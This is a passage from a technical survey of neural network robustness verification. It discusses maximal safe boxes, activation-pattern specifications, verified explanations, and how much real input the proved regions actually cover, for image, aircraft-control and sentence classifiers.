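The percentages aren't comparable because the baselines differ. SYMPHONY is not a leading verifier and was not designed for neural networks, so a warm start may save much less time in a faster tool. BMiner's smaller saving is more convincing because it was measured against α,β-CROWN. Even so, BMiner proved only 373 of 500 properties within the time limit, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN.

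Faster verification may also enlarge the regions only slightly. If the running time doubles with every extra 0.01 of radius, a verifier that is 4.4 times faster can verify a radius only about 0.02 larger in the same time.

### What the leading verifiers can handle

In 2025 and 2026, competition entrants could use a machine with one 24-gigabyte graphics processor. Each set of tasks had a total time limit of six hours, which is an average of 3.6 minutes per task for a set of 100. α,β-CROWN attempted every set in both years. The networks ranged from the 300-neuron aircraft controllers to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. In 2025, VGG-16 was in the competition's second track, which was for tasks that fewer than half of the entrants had voted to include in the main track.

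α,β-CROWN's near-perfect score in 2026 doesn't measure how much of the work it completed. As Ladner and colleagues explain, the best tool on each set gets 100 points, even if it leaves some tasks unsolved. The number of solved tasks is more informative, at 94% of the main track. But the people who propose the tasks also choose the regions and time limits, so a high success rate doesn't show how large a region the verifier could prove.

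Region sizes vary greatly between experiments. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen used radii of 0.03 to 0.1 on MNIST, which is about 8 to 25 grey levels out of 255. On a CIFAR-10 network with 7,144 ReLUs, they used a radius of 0.001, or about a quarter of one level. VeeP proved networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons safe against much larger changes, but only in one or two dimensions.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues note that verifiers still cannot handle the largest modern networks, which have billions of weights. One competition entrant, NNV, includes a statistical method for larger networks and inputs, but that method gives a probabilistic guarantee rather than a proof.

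### Training networks to be easier to verify

Another option is to change the network. Adversarial training runs an attack around each training example and teaches the network to classify the resulting point correctly. Certified training calculates a lower bound on the margin over a whole ball and adjusts the weights to raise that bound. The balls usually have a fixed radius, but the same idea works for other regions, such as boxes around sentences.

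Certified training can make a network easier to verify even if its largest safe region stays the same. The two-neuron network has a margin of 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and a simpler network has a margin of 1 − ReLU(2x₁). In a box of half-width e around the origin, both have a lowest margin of 1 − 2e. Interval bounds give this exact value for the simpler network but only 1 − 4e for the original. At e = 0.4, they can therefore prove only the simpler network safe, and certified training with interval bounds would favour it. However, the simpler network does not use x₂, so it will make more mistakes if the correct label depends on x₂.

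In their 2025 experiments, Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the critical radius in almost all cases but generally made the networks harder to verify. For one MNIST network, two forms of adversarial training led to 69 and 59 times as many verification timeouts as ordinary training. One likely reason is that the difficult queries now involve larger balls, over which more neurons are unstable.

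They also tested a network trained with DiffAI, which, like certified training, uses an approximation of all the outputs the network can produce within a ball. This network's average gap around the critical radius was 0.006, compared with 0.012 after ordinary training and 0.037 after adversarial training, and verification took less time. However, its average proved radius was not significantly larger than after ordinary training.

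Robust training often reduces accuracy. On traffic signs, one fully connected network classified 80% of test images correctly after ordinary training, but only 60% and 61% after the two forms of adversarial training. Adversarial training also reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 88% to 67%. Bosman and colleagues report that certified training, too, typically reduces accuracy significantly, takes a lot of computing power and can be unstable.

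The benefit can also depend on which verifier checks the network. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues tested two verifiers on an MNIST classifier whose training had used a different kind of bound from either. The slow verifier certified 22% of images, the fast one certified 14%, and together they certified 36%, so they must have certified almost entirely different images. At most 48% of images could have been robust, so up to 12% may have been safe without either verifier being able to prove it.

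## How can a region be reshaped so that more of it can be proved safe?

A ball has the same radius in every direction, so the nearest decision boundary limits its size in all of them. If slightly brightening one pixel changes the label a network gives a digit, the largest safe L-infinity ball allows only that slight change in every pixel, including pixels that don't affect the network's output. A binary search can find this radius, but not how far the other pixels could change. A general box can extend further in those other pixels because each of its sides has its own limit.

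### Many safe boxes are maximal

A safe box is maximal if moving any side outward would let in a counterexample. Sides already at the end of a variable's range, such as full brightness, don't count.

The two-neuron network, whose margin is 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), has many maximal boxes when both inputs must lie between −1 and 1 and the original input is (0, 0). The margin is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5 and x₁ + |x₂| is below 1. As before, the largest safe uniform box has a half-width of just under 0.5. Lowering x₁ never lowers the margin, so the left side of this box can move to −1. The resulting box is maximal and has about 1.5 times the area of the uniform one.

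Other maximal boxes are narrower in x₁ and wider in x₂. If the right side is at x₁ = b, where b is between 0 and 0.5, x₂ can be almost 1 − b in either direction. The area is just under 2(1 + b)(1 − b).

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Area just under | Permitted increase in x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 (uniform box) | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 0.2 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 1.92 | 0.2 |
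| −1 to 0 | −1 to 1 | 2 | 0 |

A search for maximal boxes therefore needs a measure of size to choose between them. Area is a bad measure here because the box with the largest area has the original input on its right-hand edge. A proof for that box covers no increase in x₁, although the network tolerates an increase of almost 0.5. The same box also has the largest sum of side lengths.

Volume alone is therefore a poor goal. One remedy is to start with the largest uniform box and only move its sides outward. In the example, this produces the box with an area of 1.5, which keeps all the tolerance of the uniform box.

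A larger box is also more likely to contain points with a different true label. For a similar reason, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) make their boxes as small as possible in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*. They write requirements for networks that replace older, trusted algorithms, for example in choosing the quality of a streamed video. Their method draws boxes around recorded inputs for which the older algorithms agree on a limited set of outputs. The boxes must contain a minimum share of those inputs but as little else as possible, because the right output for any other input is a guess. Small boxes suit requirements for what a network ought to do, but a large box is more useful for measuring where a network's label stays the same.

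### How MaRVeL moves the sides of a box

In 2023, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, introduced a system called MaRVeL that searches for a large safe box around a given input. It tries to maximise:

size of the box + λ × lowest margin in the box

In the experiments, the size is the sum of the side lengths. The number λ sets how much the search cares about staying away from decision boundaries. MaRVeL works as follows:

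1. Start with a box that contains only the original input.
2. Run a fast incomplete verifier to rule out wrong labels that can't win anywhere in the box.
3. For each remaining label, run a slower and more exact verifier to find the lowest margin and the points where it occurs. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call these the weakest points.
4. If the lowest margin is positive, save the box. Otherwise, return to the last safe box and block the sides that let in the counterexamples.
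5. Calculate how the margin at the weakest points changes with each input, and move every unblocked side a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every side is blocked or the box has almost stopped growing.

The exact verifier uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). It gives each unstable neuron an extra variable that is either 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the neuron's weighted sum. Because these variables jump between values, the verifier's calculation has no gradient to show which way each side should move. MaRVeL instead calculates the gradient of the network itself at the weakest points, which is quick.

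Suppose the box in the two-neuron example runs from −0.3 to 0.3 in both variables. The margin is lowest, at 0.4, all along the right side. At the weakest point (0.3, 0), the margin falls by 2 for every unit that x₁ rises, and x₂ has no effect. The size term pushes all four sides outward at the same speed, while the margin term pushes the left and right sides to the left. With MaRVeL's initial weighting, the box grows mainly where there is room. The left side moves outward 2.4 times as fast as the top and bottom, and the right side moves slightly inward.

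During the search, MaRVeL reduces λ if the box grows too slowly or contains a counterexample, so that size counts for more. This could lead it to propose unsafe boxes, but the verifier checks every proposal, and MaRVeL returns only a box that has passed.

### Blocking the sides that let in counterexamples

A new counterexample must lie beyond at least one side of the last safe box. If it lies beyond several, blocking any one of those sides would exclude it, but MaRVeL blocks them all.

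Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and ten labels. The search starts at (0.075, 0.93), and by step 25 the top of the box has reached 1, the end of the range. At step 89, the verifier finds a counterexample at (0.88, 0.649), beyond the right side and the bottom, so MaRVeL blocks both. At the next step, it finds another beyond the left side. With all four sides blocked, the search ends with a box from 0.065 to 0.878 in the first input and from 0.649 to 1 in the second. Its average side length is about 7% below the best possible.

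Blocking every side involved can stop some sides too early. The theorem that MaRVeL's boxes are maximal assumes that MaRVeL blocks the smallest set of sides that excludes every counterexample. It also assumes small steps, an exact verifier, and a search that ends because every side is blocked. The experiments don't meet all these conditions, so the boxes, though safe, may not be maximal. To save time, the verifier treats at most 200 neurons in each layer exactly, and each search is limited to one hour.

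The shortcut of blocking every side still helps in practice, because counterexamples tend to occur in groups. If MaRVeL blocks only one side, it often finds a neighbouring counterexample at the next step. Within an hour, gentler methods produced boxes whose average side length was at most 80% of that from blocking every side.

### Earlier methods relied on looser bounds

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), had already searched for boxes with unequal sides. Their boxes are symmetric, so each variable can rise and fall by the same amount εⱼ. They maximise the sum of log εⱼ, which also maximises the volume. No variable can lose all its tolerance, because log εⱼ falls without limit as εⱼ approaches zero. But in the two-neuron example, the largest symmetric box is the uniform one, because extending the left side would mean extending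 the right side too. In 2021, Li and colleagues adapted the approach to boxes that can extend further on one side of the input than on the other.

Both methods use linear relaxations, as incomplete verifiers do. These have gradients, so an optimiser can adjust the box and the bounds together. However, the optimiser has to stop when the bound reaches zero, which can happen well before the true margin reaches zero. Liu and colleagues lose further precision by bounding each label's score separately instead of bounding the margin.

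Loose bounds can distort a box's shape as well as its size. When both inputs in the two-neuron example lie between −0.3 and 0.3, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin. Moving the left side out to −1 adds no point with a lower margin, so the true minimum stays at 0.4. But the bound falls to about −0.01, because each neuron's weighted sum now has a wider range and its triangle is larger. An optimiser relying on this bound would have to stop the left side at about −0.9 or shrink the box elsewhere, even though the whole extended box is safe.

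Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen compared MaRVeL with both earlier methods. On two-dimensional data, where a grid search can find the best possible box, the average side length of MaRVeL's boxes was 93% of the optimum. The earlier methods reached at most 26%. On larger problems, including images and malicious PDF files, MaRVeL's sides were 5.1 times as long on average, but its running time was 19.9 times that of the earlier methods, or about 34 minutes per input. Stopping at the first counterexample cut this to 8 minutes, but continuing the search with blocked sides made the average side 1.8 times as long.

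Only part of the gain comes from reshaping, because MaRVeL also uses a better verifier. The table separates the two effects for four networks. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing, and brightness runs from 0 to 1.

| Network | Uniform box, relaxed bounds | Unequal box, relaxed bounds | Uniform box, MILP | MaRVeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | 0.024 | 0.026–0.027 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
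| MNIST, 200 neurons | 0.020 | 0.022–0.025 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 500 neurons | 0.010 | 0.014–0.015 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 800 neurons | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

On the smaller MNIST network, switching to the MILP verifier tripled the side of the largest uniform box, and allowing unequal sides then multiplied the average side by 2.7. On Fashion-MNIST, the same two changes gave factors of 2.8 and 1.3. With relaxed bounds, unequal sides made little difference on MNIST.

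The regions remain small on harder problems. For two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, MaRVeL's boxes had average sides of 0.005 and 0.008, or between one and two grey levels. Boxes with the same average side can also have very different shapes. An average side of 0.196 could mean that every pixel can vary over a fifth of the brightness scale, or that a fifth of the pixels can take any value and the rest can't change.

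### Following the network's own boundaries

In the two-neuron example, even the largest safe box leaves out more than a quarter of the area where the network gives the expected label, because part of that area's boundary is slanted and a box's sides are parallel to the axes. Activation patterns, which fix some neurons as on or off, can produce regions with slanted sides. If a pattern fixes every neuron up to some layer, each condition is a linear inequality in the inputs, so the inputs that match the pattern form a single region with flat sides.

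In the example, the pattern "both neurons off" gives a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The margin is 1 throughout. Both neurons must be off, because (1, −1) and (1, 1) each switch off a different neuron and have a margin of −1. The triangle's area is 1, about the same as that of the largest uniform box, but the original input is at its tip, so the region allows no increase in x₁, as with the largest box.

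In their work on property inference, Gopinath and colleagues find such patterns by recording which neurons are on and off for a single input. They use Reluplex to check whether every input with the same pattern gets the same label. If so, they remove the conditions on the last hidden layer and check again, then continue backwards one layer at a time. When removing a layer's conditions makes the proof fail, they restore them and test that layer's neurons individually, so that every condition left in the pattern is necessary.

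These regions are often tiny. On an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, half of the 22 patterns matched fewer than 20 images each, although one matched 3,904.

To find broader patterns, the researchers restrict only one hidden layer. Inputs can then take different routes through the earlier layers, so the region may consist of many separate flat-sided pieces. This method proposes patterns from data:

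1. Run the network on a large set of inputs. Record its label for each one and which neurons in the chosen layer are on.
2. Train a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the label from those neurons.
3. Treat each path through the tree as a candidate pattern, and discard any that the data contradict.
4. Give the remaining candidates to Reluplex, starting with those that match the most inputs.
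5. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, add conditions on neurons that behaved the same way for every matching input, and try again.

Gopinath and colleagues applied this to one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. A pattern in the fifth layer matched about 109,000 of 384,221 inputs, and the network advised "clear of conflict" for all of them. But Reluplex could prove that the pattern guarantees this advice only after the researchers narrowed the region by restricting 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. They also added the states of the earlier layers to get flat-sided regions, and Reluplex proved 3,600 of these in about a minute each. Together those regions matched only 5,532 inputs, about 1.5 each.

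Activation patterns can also help to prove a property across a region that somebody has already chosen. One property required the network to output "clear of conflict" across a large region with the intruder 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, and Reluplex had not finished checking it after 12 hours. The researchers collected the activation patterns of labelled inputs in that region and, in an hour, proved the property for every input there that shared one of those patterns. They then divided the rest of the region into parts and checked them in parallel. The slowest part took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Some of the saving came from running so many checks in parallel, but the patterns gave the researchers a way to divide the problem.

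### Searching for the coarsest pattern that still works

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a pattern of neuron states for a whole class of inputs. If a neuron is in the same state, on or off, for almost all the training images of a digit (at least 99% on MNIST), the pattern requires that state. Otherwise, the pattern leaves the neuron unrestricted.

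This pattern usually includes neurons that are unnecessary for the proof. Removing a neuron's condition makes the region larger or leaves it unchanged, so the aim is to remove as many conditions as possible while the verifier can still prove the label. A pattern is minimal if removing any one of its conditions would make the proof fail. An input can have several minimal patterns with different numbers of neurons, just as it can have several maximal boxes.

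Geng and colleagues tried three methods:

- **Coarsen** removes one condition at a time and runs Marabou after each removal. If the proof fails, it restores the condition.
- **StochCoarsen** removes random groups of conditions. A successful proof eliminates many neurons at once.
- **OptAdvPrune** begins with attacks. If an adversarial example switches a neuron to a different state from the one in the pattern, that neuron may be needed to exclude the example. The method keeps all such neurons, drops the others and only then runs the verifier.

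The results below are for the digit 0 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons.

| Pattern | Neurons restricted | Verifier calls | Test images of 0 that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Coarsen found the broadest pattern but needed a verifier call for every neuron in the starting pattern. StochCoarsen achieved most of the improvement with 4% of the calls. On a smaller network for diagnosing breast cancer, Coarsen reduced the patterns for the two labels from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32. The share of test cases that matched the patterns rose from about 81% to about 95%.

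These patterns may not be minimal, because the method kept a neuron whenever a verifier call reached its five-minute limit. Geng and colleagues accept a pattern if it guarantees the label either everywhere or only within a ball around a reference input. In the second case, the safe region is the overlap of the pattern and the ball, so an image can match the pattern but lie outside the region that was proved safe. The percentages of matching images are therefore upper limits on the percentages that the proofs cover.

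Coarsen also made the region for the digit 0 an estimated 10⁸ times larger in volume, which is equivalent to making each of the 784 sides of a box only 2.4% longer. The estimate comes from measuring how far each pixel in an image near the middle of the region can change on its own before the pattern breaks, then multiplying those distances. It is rough because the pixels may not all be able to change that far together, in which case the resulting box extends outside the real region.

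Geng and colleagues could not feasibly verify patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they studied. They used OptAdvPrune to estimate patterns for the five largest classes, then attacked images that matched a pattern. None of the resulting adversarial examples fitted that pattern. This is not a proof, but it suggests that the patterns may help detect attacks.

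### Why activation patterns are hard to interpret

An engineer can't tell from a list of 480 neurons what the matching images look like, so it is hard to judge whether every input in the region should have the same label. Geng and colleagues hope that shorter patterns will be easier to translate into rules that people can understand, but they leave this to future work.

Gopinath and colleagues make their regions easier to read by fitting boxes inside them. Because the regions have flat sides, linear programming can find the box with the greatest total side length. Every point in the box matches the pattern, so any guarantee for the pattern also applies to the box. On the aircraft network, this turns a list of neurons into limits on distance, angle and speed. Experts on the system confirmed that some of these rules are valid.

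However, the box may be much smaller than the region around it. The method also limits each side to the range of values in the matching data, so a variable with the same value in all the matching inputs can't vary within the box. Of the 20 aircraft boxes that the paper lists, 18 fix at least one variable, usually the intruder's heading relative to the drone, and so have no volume.

For 784-pixel images, even a box is hard to interpret because it has a pair of limits for each pixel. Gopinath and colleagues display it as two pictures, one with every pixel at its lower limit and one with every pixel at its upper limit. These give some idea of the region, but many of the images in between may look like neither.

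### Freeing some variables and fixing the rest

A verified explanation defines a simpler box, in which some variables can each change by up to a radius ε and the others keep their original values. If a verifier proves that the label can't change within this box, the fixed variables are enough to guarantee the label as long as the free ones stay within ε. Researchers therefore call the set of fixed variables an explanation. It is optimal if freeing any one of them would allow a counterexample, so an optimal explanation resembles a maximal box of this kind.

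With ε = 0.6, the two-neuron network is unsafe if both inputs can vary. It is still unsafe if x₂ is fixed at 0, because (0.6, 0) has a margin of −0.2. But if x₁ is fixed at 0, the margin never falls below 0.4. The explanation is therefore x₁ alone, and the safe region is a line segment of length 1.2.

The standard algorithm goes through the variables one at a time. It frees each one in addition to those already freed, then runs the verifier. The variable stays free if the proof succeeds and becomes fixed if the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time. The order matters because freeing one variable can prevent the algorithm from freeing another later.

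De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, speed this up with the FaVeX algorithm. It first tries to free variables in large groups and halves any group that fails. Once a single variable fails, it switches to testing the rest one by one. It also reuses the splits from earlier proofs. It searches for counterexamples by starting from the input that came closest to being one in the previous search and changing only the newly freed variable. It chooses the order by freeing each variable alone, calculating a lower bound on the margin, and putting the variables with the highest bounds first.

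On an MNIST network with 100 ReLUs and a radius of 0.2, FaVeX fixed about 83 of the 784 pixels on average and freed the rest. It took 48 seconds per image, compared with 146 for repeated halving and 243 for testing every pixel individually.

Larger networks produce many timeouts. On a convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.25, FaVeX with the standard definition fixed an average of 452 pixels and took four hours per image. The verifier found no counterexamples, so FaVeX fixed all of those pixels because of timeouts. Some or all of them might have been safe to free.

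De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a different definition that separates pixels with a counterexample from pixels with a timeout. After a timeout, the algorithm lets the unresolved pixel vary while it tests the remaining ones. This makes counterexamples easier to find but proofs harder. In their nine-variable example, the first five variables can be free, the sixth leads to a counterexample and the seventh leads to a timeout. If the seventh is then fixed, the verifier proves that the eighth can be free and times out on the ninth. If the seventh keeps varying, the verifier finds counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth.

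On the large network, the new definition reduced the time per image to 74 minutes, averaged over only three images. On average, FaVeX found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 unresolved. The counterexamples gave more information about the fixed pixels by showing that these 207 matter, at least in combination with the unresolved ones. The safe region did not grow, because the final proof still requires both groups to stay fixed, and the number of free pixels fell slightly from 332 to 327.

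Fixing any pixel gives the box zero width in that pixel's dimension, and therefore zero volume, no matter how many other pixels are free. Another image of the same digit falls outside the box if any fixed pixel differs by a single grey level.

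## Do the proved regions contain the inputs that matter?

A proof about a region helps only for inputs inside it. Nobody can list in advance every input a classifier will receive. As Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen note, the set of relevant regions has no formal definition, so researchers often approximate it with balls around test inputs. Measured coverage therefore depends on which inputs researchers choose to count.

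### Verifiability and generalisability

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use two scores for a set of candidate regions:

- verifiability = regions that the verifier proves safe / all candidate regions
- generalisability = relevant new inputs inside at least one region / all relevant new inputs

Verifiability depends on the network and the verifier. Generalisability depends only on the regions and on the chosen inputs.

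Verifiability and generalisability are each easy to raise alone. A ReLU network's outputs change continuously, so if the margin is positive at an example, it stays positive throughout some ball around that example. Shrinking the balls far enough can therefore bring verifiability close to 100% for any set of correctly classified examples. But such balls contain almost nothing except the examples themselves, so their generalisability is close to zero. A single region that covers every possible input has high generalisability but low verifiability.

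Covering more inputs also makes a region harder to prove safe. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that a region containing many varied inputs has the unstable neurons of all of them.

Verifiability and generalisability can both be high even when few new inputs fall inside the proved regions. Suppose the verifier proves nine of ten candidate regions safe, but all nine are tiny. The tenth is large and contains 95 of 100 new inputs, but the verifier fails to prove it safe. Verifiability is 90% and generalisability is 95%, yet the nine proved regions may contain none of the new inputs. The share of new inputs that fall inside proved regions is what matters in operation.

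### Two sets of sentences

Casadio and colleagues studied small classifiers that could screen questions to a chatbot. Their first dataset, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 sentences. Half of them ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine, which some laws require a chatbot to answer honestly. The second dataset has 2,917 questions, including 1,417 medical queries that a chatbot may need to decline.

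Sentence-BERT, a language model, turned each sentence into a vector, and the classifier took 30 numbers as input. The classifier had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and correctly labelled 93.57% of the robot test sentences and 94.49% of the medical ones. The sentence tasks in the annual verification competition grew out of this work.

The researchers drew boxes only around the robot-identity questions and the medical queries. The other sentences in each dataset have no shared meaning, so there is no reason to expect them to form a region. They built the boxes in three ways:

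1. Put a box of fixed half-width, 0.005 or 0.05, around every sentence.
2. Group the sentences with k-means and draw a box around each cluster, then shrink any box that contains a sentence with the other label.
3. Reword each sentence automatically and draw the smallest box around the original and its rewordings.

The shrinking step moves one side of the box just past the unwanted sentence, choosing the side whose move excludes the fewest wanted sentences. As Casadio and colleagues acknowledge, this leaves the unwanted sentence just outside the box, so points very close to it remain inside. If the network gives those points the same label as the unwanted sentence, the box can't pass verification.

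For all the boxes, the researchers also rotated the data so that the directions in which the sentences varied most lined up with the axes. Without rotation, points strung along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) need a box with an area of 1, but if the diagonal becomes an axis, the box can be as thin as the points allow.

The test of generalisability used 144,500 variations of the robot questions and 11,209 of the medical queries. Most came from simple rules, such as inserting a typing error, deleting a word or changing the word order. Some of the medical variations came from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites whole sentences.

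### Small boxes were safe but nearly empty

The table gives the main results for networks with ordinary training. ERAN is an incomplete verifier and Marabou a complete one.

| Boxes | Sentences | ERAN proved | Marabou proved | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width 0.005 | Robot | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Half-width 0.005 | Medical | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Half-width 0.05 | Robot | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
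| Half-width 0.05 | Medical | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Around word-level rewordings | Robot | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Around Polyjuice rewrites | Medical | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

Verifying a high proportion of boxes can mean little by itself. ERAN proved almost all of the narrowest medical boxes safe, but together they contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Making the boxes ten times wider multiplied each one's volume by 10³⁰, and together they then contained more than a quarter of the new sentences, but ERAN could prove only one box in twenty safe.

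The cluster boxes come closest to DeepSafe's method, but with 50 to 250 clusters, ERAN never proved more than 4.08% of them safe. Even with 250 clusters of about 14 robot questions each, the boxes had sides about twice as long as those of the boxes with half-width 0.05, which in 30 dimensions makes their volume several hundred million times larger. A single shrunken box around all the robot questions contained 50.91% of the new sentences, but ERAN could not prove it safe.

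### Why boxes of equal volume gave different results

The boxes around word-level rewordings had nearly the same average volume as the robot boxes of half-width 0.05 (1.28 × 10⁻³⁰ against 1.00 × 10⁻³⁰). But Marabou proved over six times as many of the rewording boxes, and those boxes contained more of the new sentences.

The difference lies in their shape. Suppose a sentence is at (0, 0), and rewording it moves it by up to 0.2 in either direction along the first axis but only 0.05 along the second. A box around the rewordings measures 0.4 by 0.1. A square with the same area and center has sides of 0.2, so it extends 0.1 in either direction along each axis. If the network's label changes where the second coordinate reaches 0.08, the box is safe but the square is not. The square also misses every rewording that moves the sentence more than 0.1 along the first axis.

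For the medical queries, the better shape helped only with the proofs. Marabou proved 61.57% of the boxes around Polyjuice rewrites, compared with 37.96% of the fixed-width boxes. The Polyjuice boxes contained just 28 more new sentences, although their average volume was 200 times larger. ERAN proved 5% of the fixed-width boxes, but comparing that with Marabou's 61.57% would attribute to the shape an improvement that came partly from the verifier.

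A region's volume is a poor guide to its usefulness. The word-level boxes filled about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of the smallest box around all the training sentences, yet they contained almost half of the new sentences.

The last column of the table counts sentences in all the candidate boxes, including the boxes that failed verification. Multiplying the two percentages suggests that roughly 6% of the new robot questions and 18% of the new medical queries lay inside proved boxes. This assumes the boxes Marabou proved held as many sentences, on average, as the other boxes. They probably held fewer, since smaller boxes are easier to prove.

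### What training added

Casadio and colleagues also tried to make the networks easier to verify. One method added reworded sentences to the training data. Another was adversarial training, with attacks either in the fixed-width boxes or in the boxes around rewordings. In the boxes around rewordings, the attack steps were longer along the longer sides.

| Training | Robot: word-level boxes proved | Robot: test accuracy | Medical: Polyjuice boxes proved | Medical: test accuracy |
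|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 93.57% | 61.57% | 94.49% |
| Extra reworded sentences | 11.30% | 94.59% | 38.22% | 93.19% |
| Attacks in boxes of half-width 0.05 | 41.93% | 92.24% | 66.22% | 95.04% |
| Attacks in boxes around rewordings | 45.12% | 92.37% | 82.24% | 93.49% |

These results all come from Marabou. Extra examples did not help, and they made verification much harder for the medical queries. Training on individual points does not ensure that a network behaves well between them.

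Attacks inside boxes did help, though they lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when the boxes followed the rewordings. The researchers attribute the gain to the boxes' meaning-based shape. That explanation fits the medical results, but for the robot questions, attacks in plain fixed-width boxes produced most of the same gain.

Training raises the share of candidate boxes that pass without changing which sentences lie in them, so more of those sentences fall inside a proved region. The same rough multiplication now gives about 22% for the robot questions and 24% for the medical queries. Training had little effect on the large cluster boxes, where the best result was 6%.

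A stronger verifier also helps. On the best medical network, α,β-CROWN proved 88.41% of the Polyjuice boxes safe, so at least 6% of the boxes were safe even though Marabou had not proved them.

### How new were the new sentences?

The new sentences came from the same original questions as the boxes, and largely from the same kinds of rewording. For instance, the word-level boxes used six rules, and the test applied those six plus five rules for typing errors. Some of the new sentences may have been identical to ones used to build the boxes, since changing the tense of "Are you a robot?" gives the same sentence every time, and Casadio and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates.

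A simple calculation suggests that repeats could matter a great deal. Each word-level box surrounds seven points, the original and six rewordings. An eighth point from the same distribution has a 6/8 chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the seven in any one variable. If the 30 variables were independent, its chance of doing so in all of them would be 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. The measured figure, 47.67%, is more than 2,000 times higher. Repeats need not explain the whole difference, because the variables are not independent and a sentence can also fall into a box built around a similar question. But the figure is weak evidence of how many questions from real users would fall inside the boxes.

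A later experiment in the same work counted only sentences inside proved boxes. Its rewordings included typing errors, word changes and rewrites by the chatbot Vicuna, but excluded any whose vector pointed in a very different direction from the original sentence's. After adversarial training, the proved boxes contained 21.65% of the rewordings from the robot dataset and 70.6% of those from the medical dataset.

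These numbers may be less useful than they look, because the test sentences appear to be the same ones the researchers used to build the boxes, before discarding any. Both totals, 44,013 and 15,530, match exactly. If no sentences had been discarded, every rewording would lie in its own sentence's box, so the share of rewordings inside proved boxes would mostly repeat the share of boxes proved. The results fit this explanation. For the ordinary medical network, Marabou proved 58.71% of the boxes, and those boxes contained 58.82% of the rewordings.

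Some of the rewordings are also unlike anything a patient would type. For example, Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" A better test would use questions that other people wrote independently. Casadio and colleagues had separate test questions, but they used them to measure accuracy and didn't count how many fell inside the boxes.

### The embedding gap

Every list of 784 brightness values is an image, even if it is only noise. But although the language model maps every sentence to a vector, most vectors do not correspond to any sentence, and there is no reliable way to turn a vector back into words. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap.

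As with the boxes around toxic prompts, a box can therefore fail verification because of a point that no sentence maps to. A proof can also cover a box whose only real sentence is the one at its centre.

The proof also covers only what happens after the language model has produced its vector. If rewording a question moves its vector far enough, the new vector may land outside every box, even if the two questions seem similar to a person. The results therefore depend on the language model. After adversarial training, Marabou proved 73% of the medical boxes with Sentence-BERT, but at most 25% with two larger models. A separate problem is that sentences with different meanings can have vectors close together, so a region may contain sentences whose true label differs from the region's label.

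### Tests on held-out images and prompts

Checking the regions against inputs that were not used to build them is a stricter test. Geng and colleagues did this for MNIST in 2022. For every digit, even the two most similar images differed in at least one pixel by more than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. They report that balls around the training images contained 0% of the test images, so a verifier could prove every ball safe without covering any test image.

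Their activation patterns did much better. The abstract gives a figure of 84% of the MNIST data, but this refers to 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1. The trade-off depends on how many training images must agree before a pattern fixes a neuron as on or off:

| Agreement required | Test images of 1 that match | Is the region safe? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | No, it contains counterexamples |
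| 99% | 84% | Yes |
| 95% | 40% | Yes, because it lies inside the 99% region |
| 90% | 11% | Yes, for the same reason |

Requiring less agreement fixes more neurons, which makes the region smaller. At the 99% level, between 71% and 82% of the test images of each digit other than 1 matched that digit's pattern, but the proof across the whole input space was for the digit 1. This is still the best coverage of unseen images described here, and it came from regions based on the network's behaviour rather than on distance.

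Kezins and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on their three toxicity classifiers. They built boxes from the internal representations of 9,900 harmful prompts and checked how many of another 100 fell inside. A single box contained 83% of the held-out prompts for the classifier based on GPT-2, but only 23% for the one based on the much larger Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting the prompts into clusters and building a box for each lowered the GPT-2 figure to about 61% and raised the Llama figure to at most 28%.

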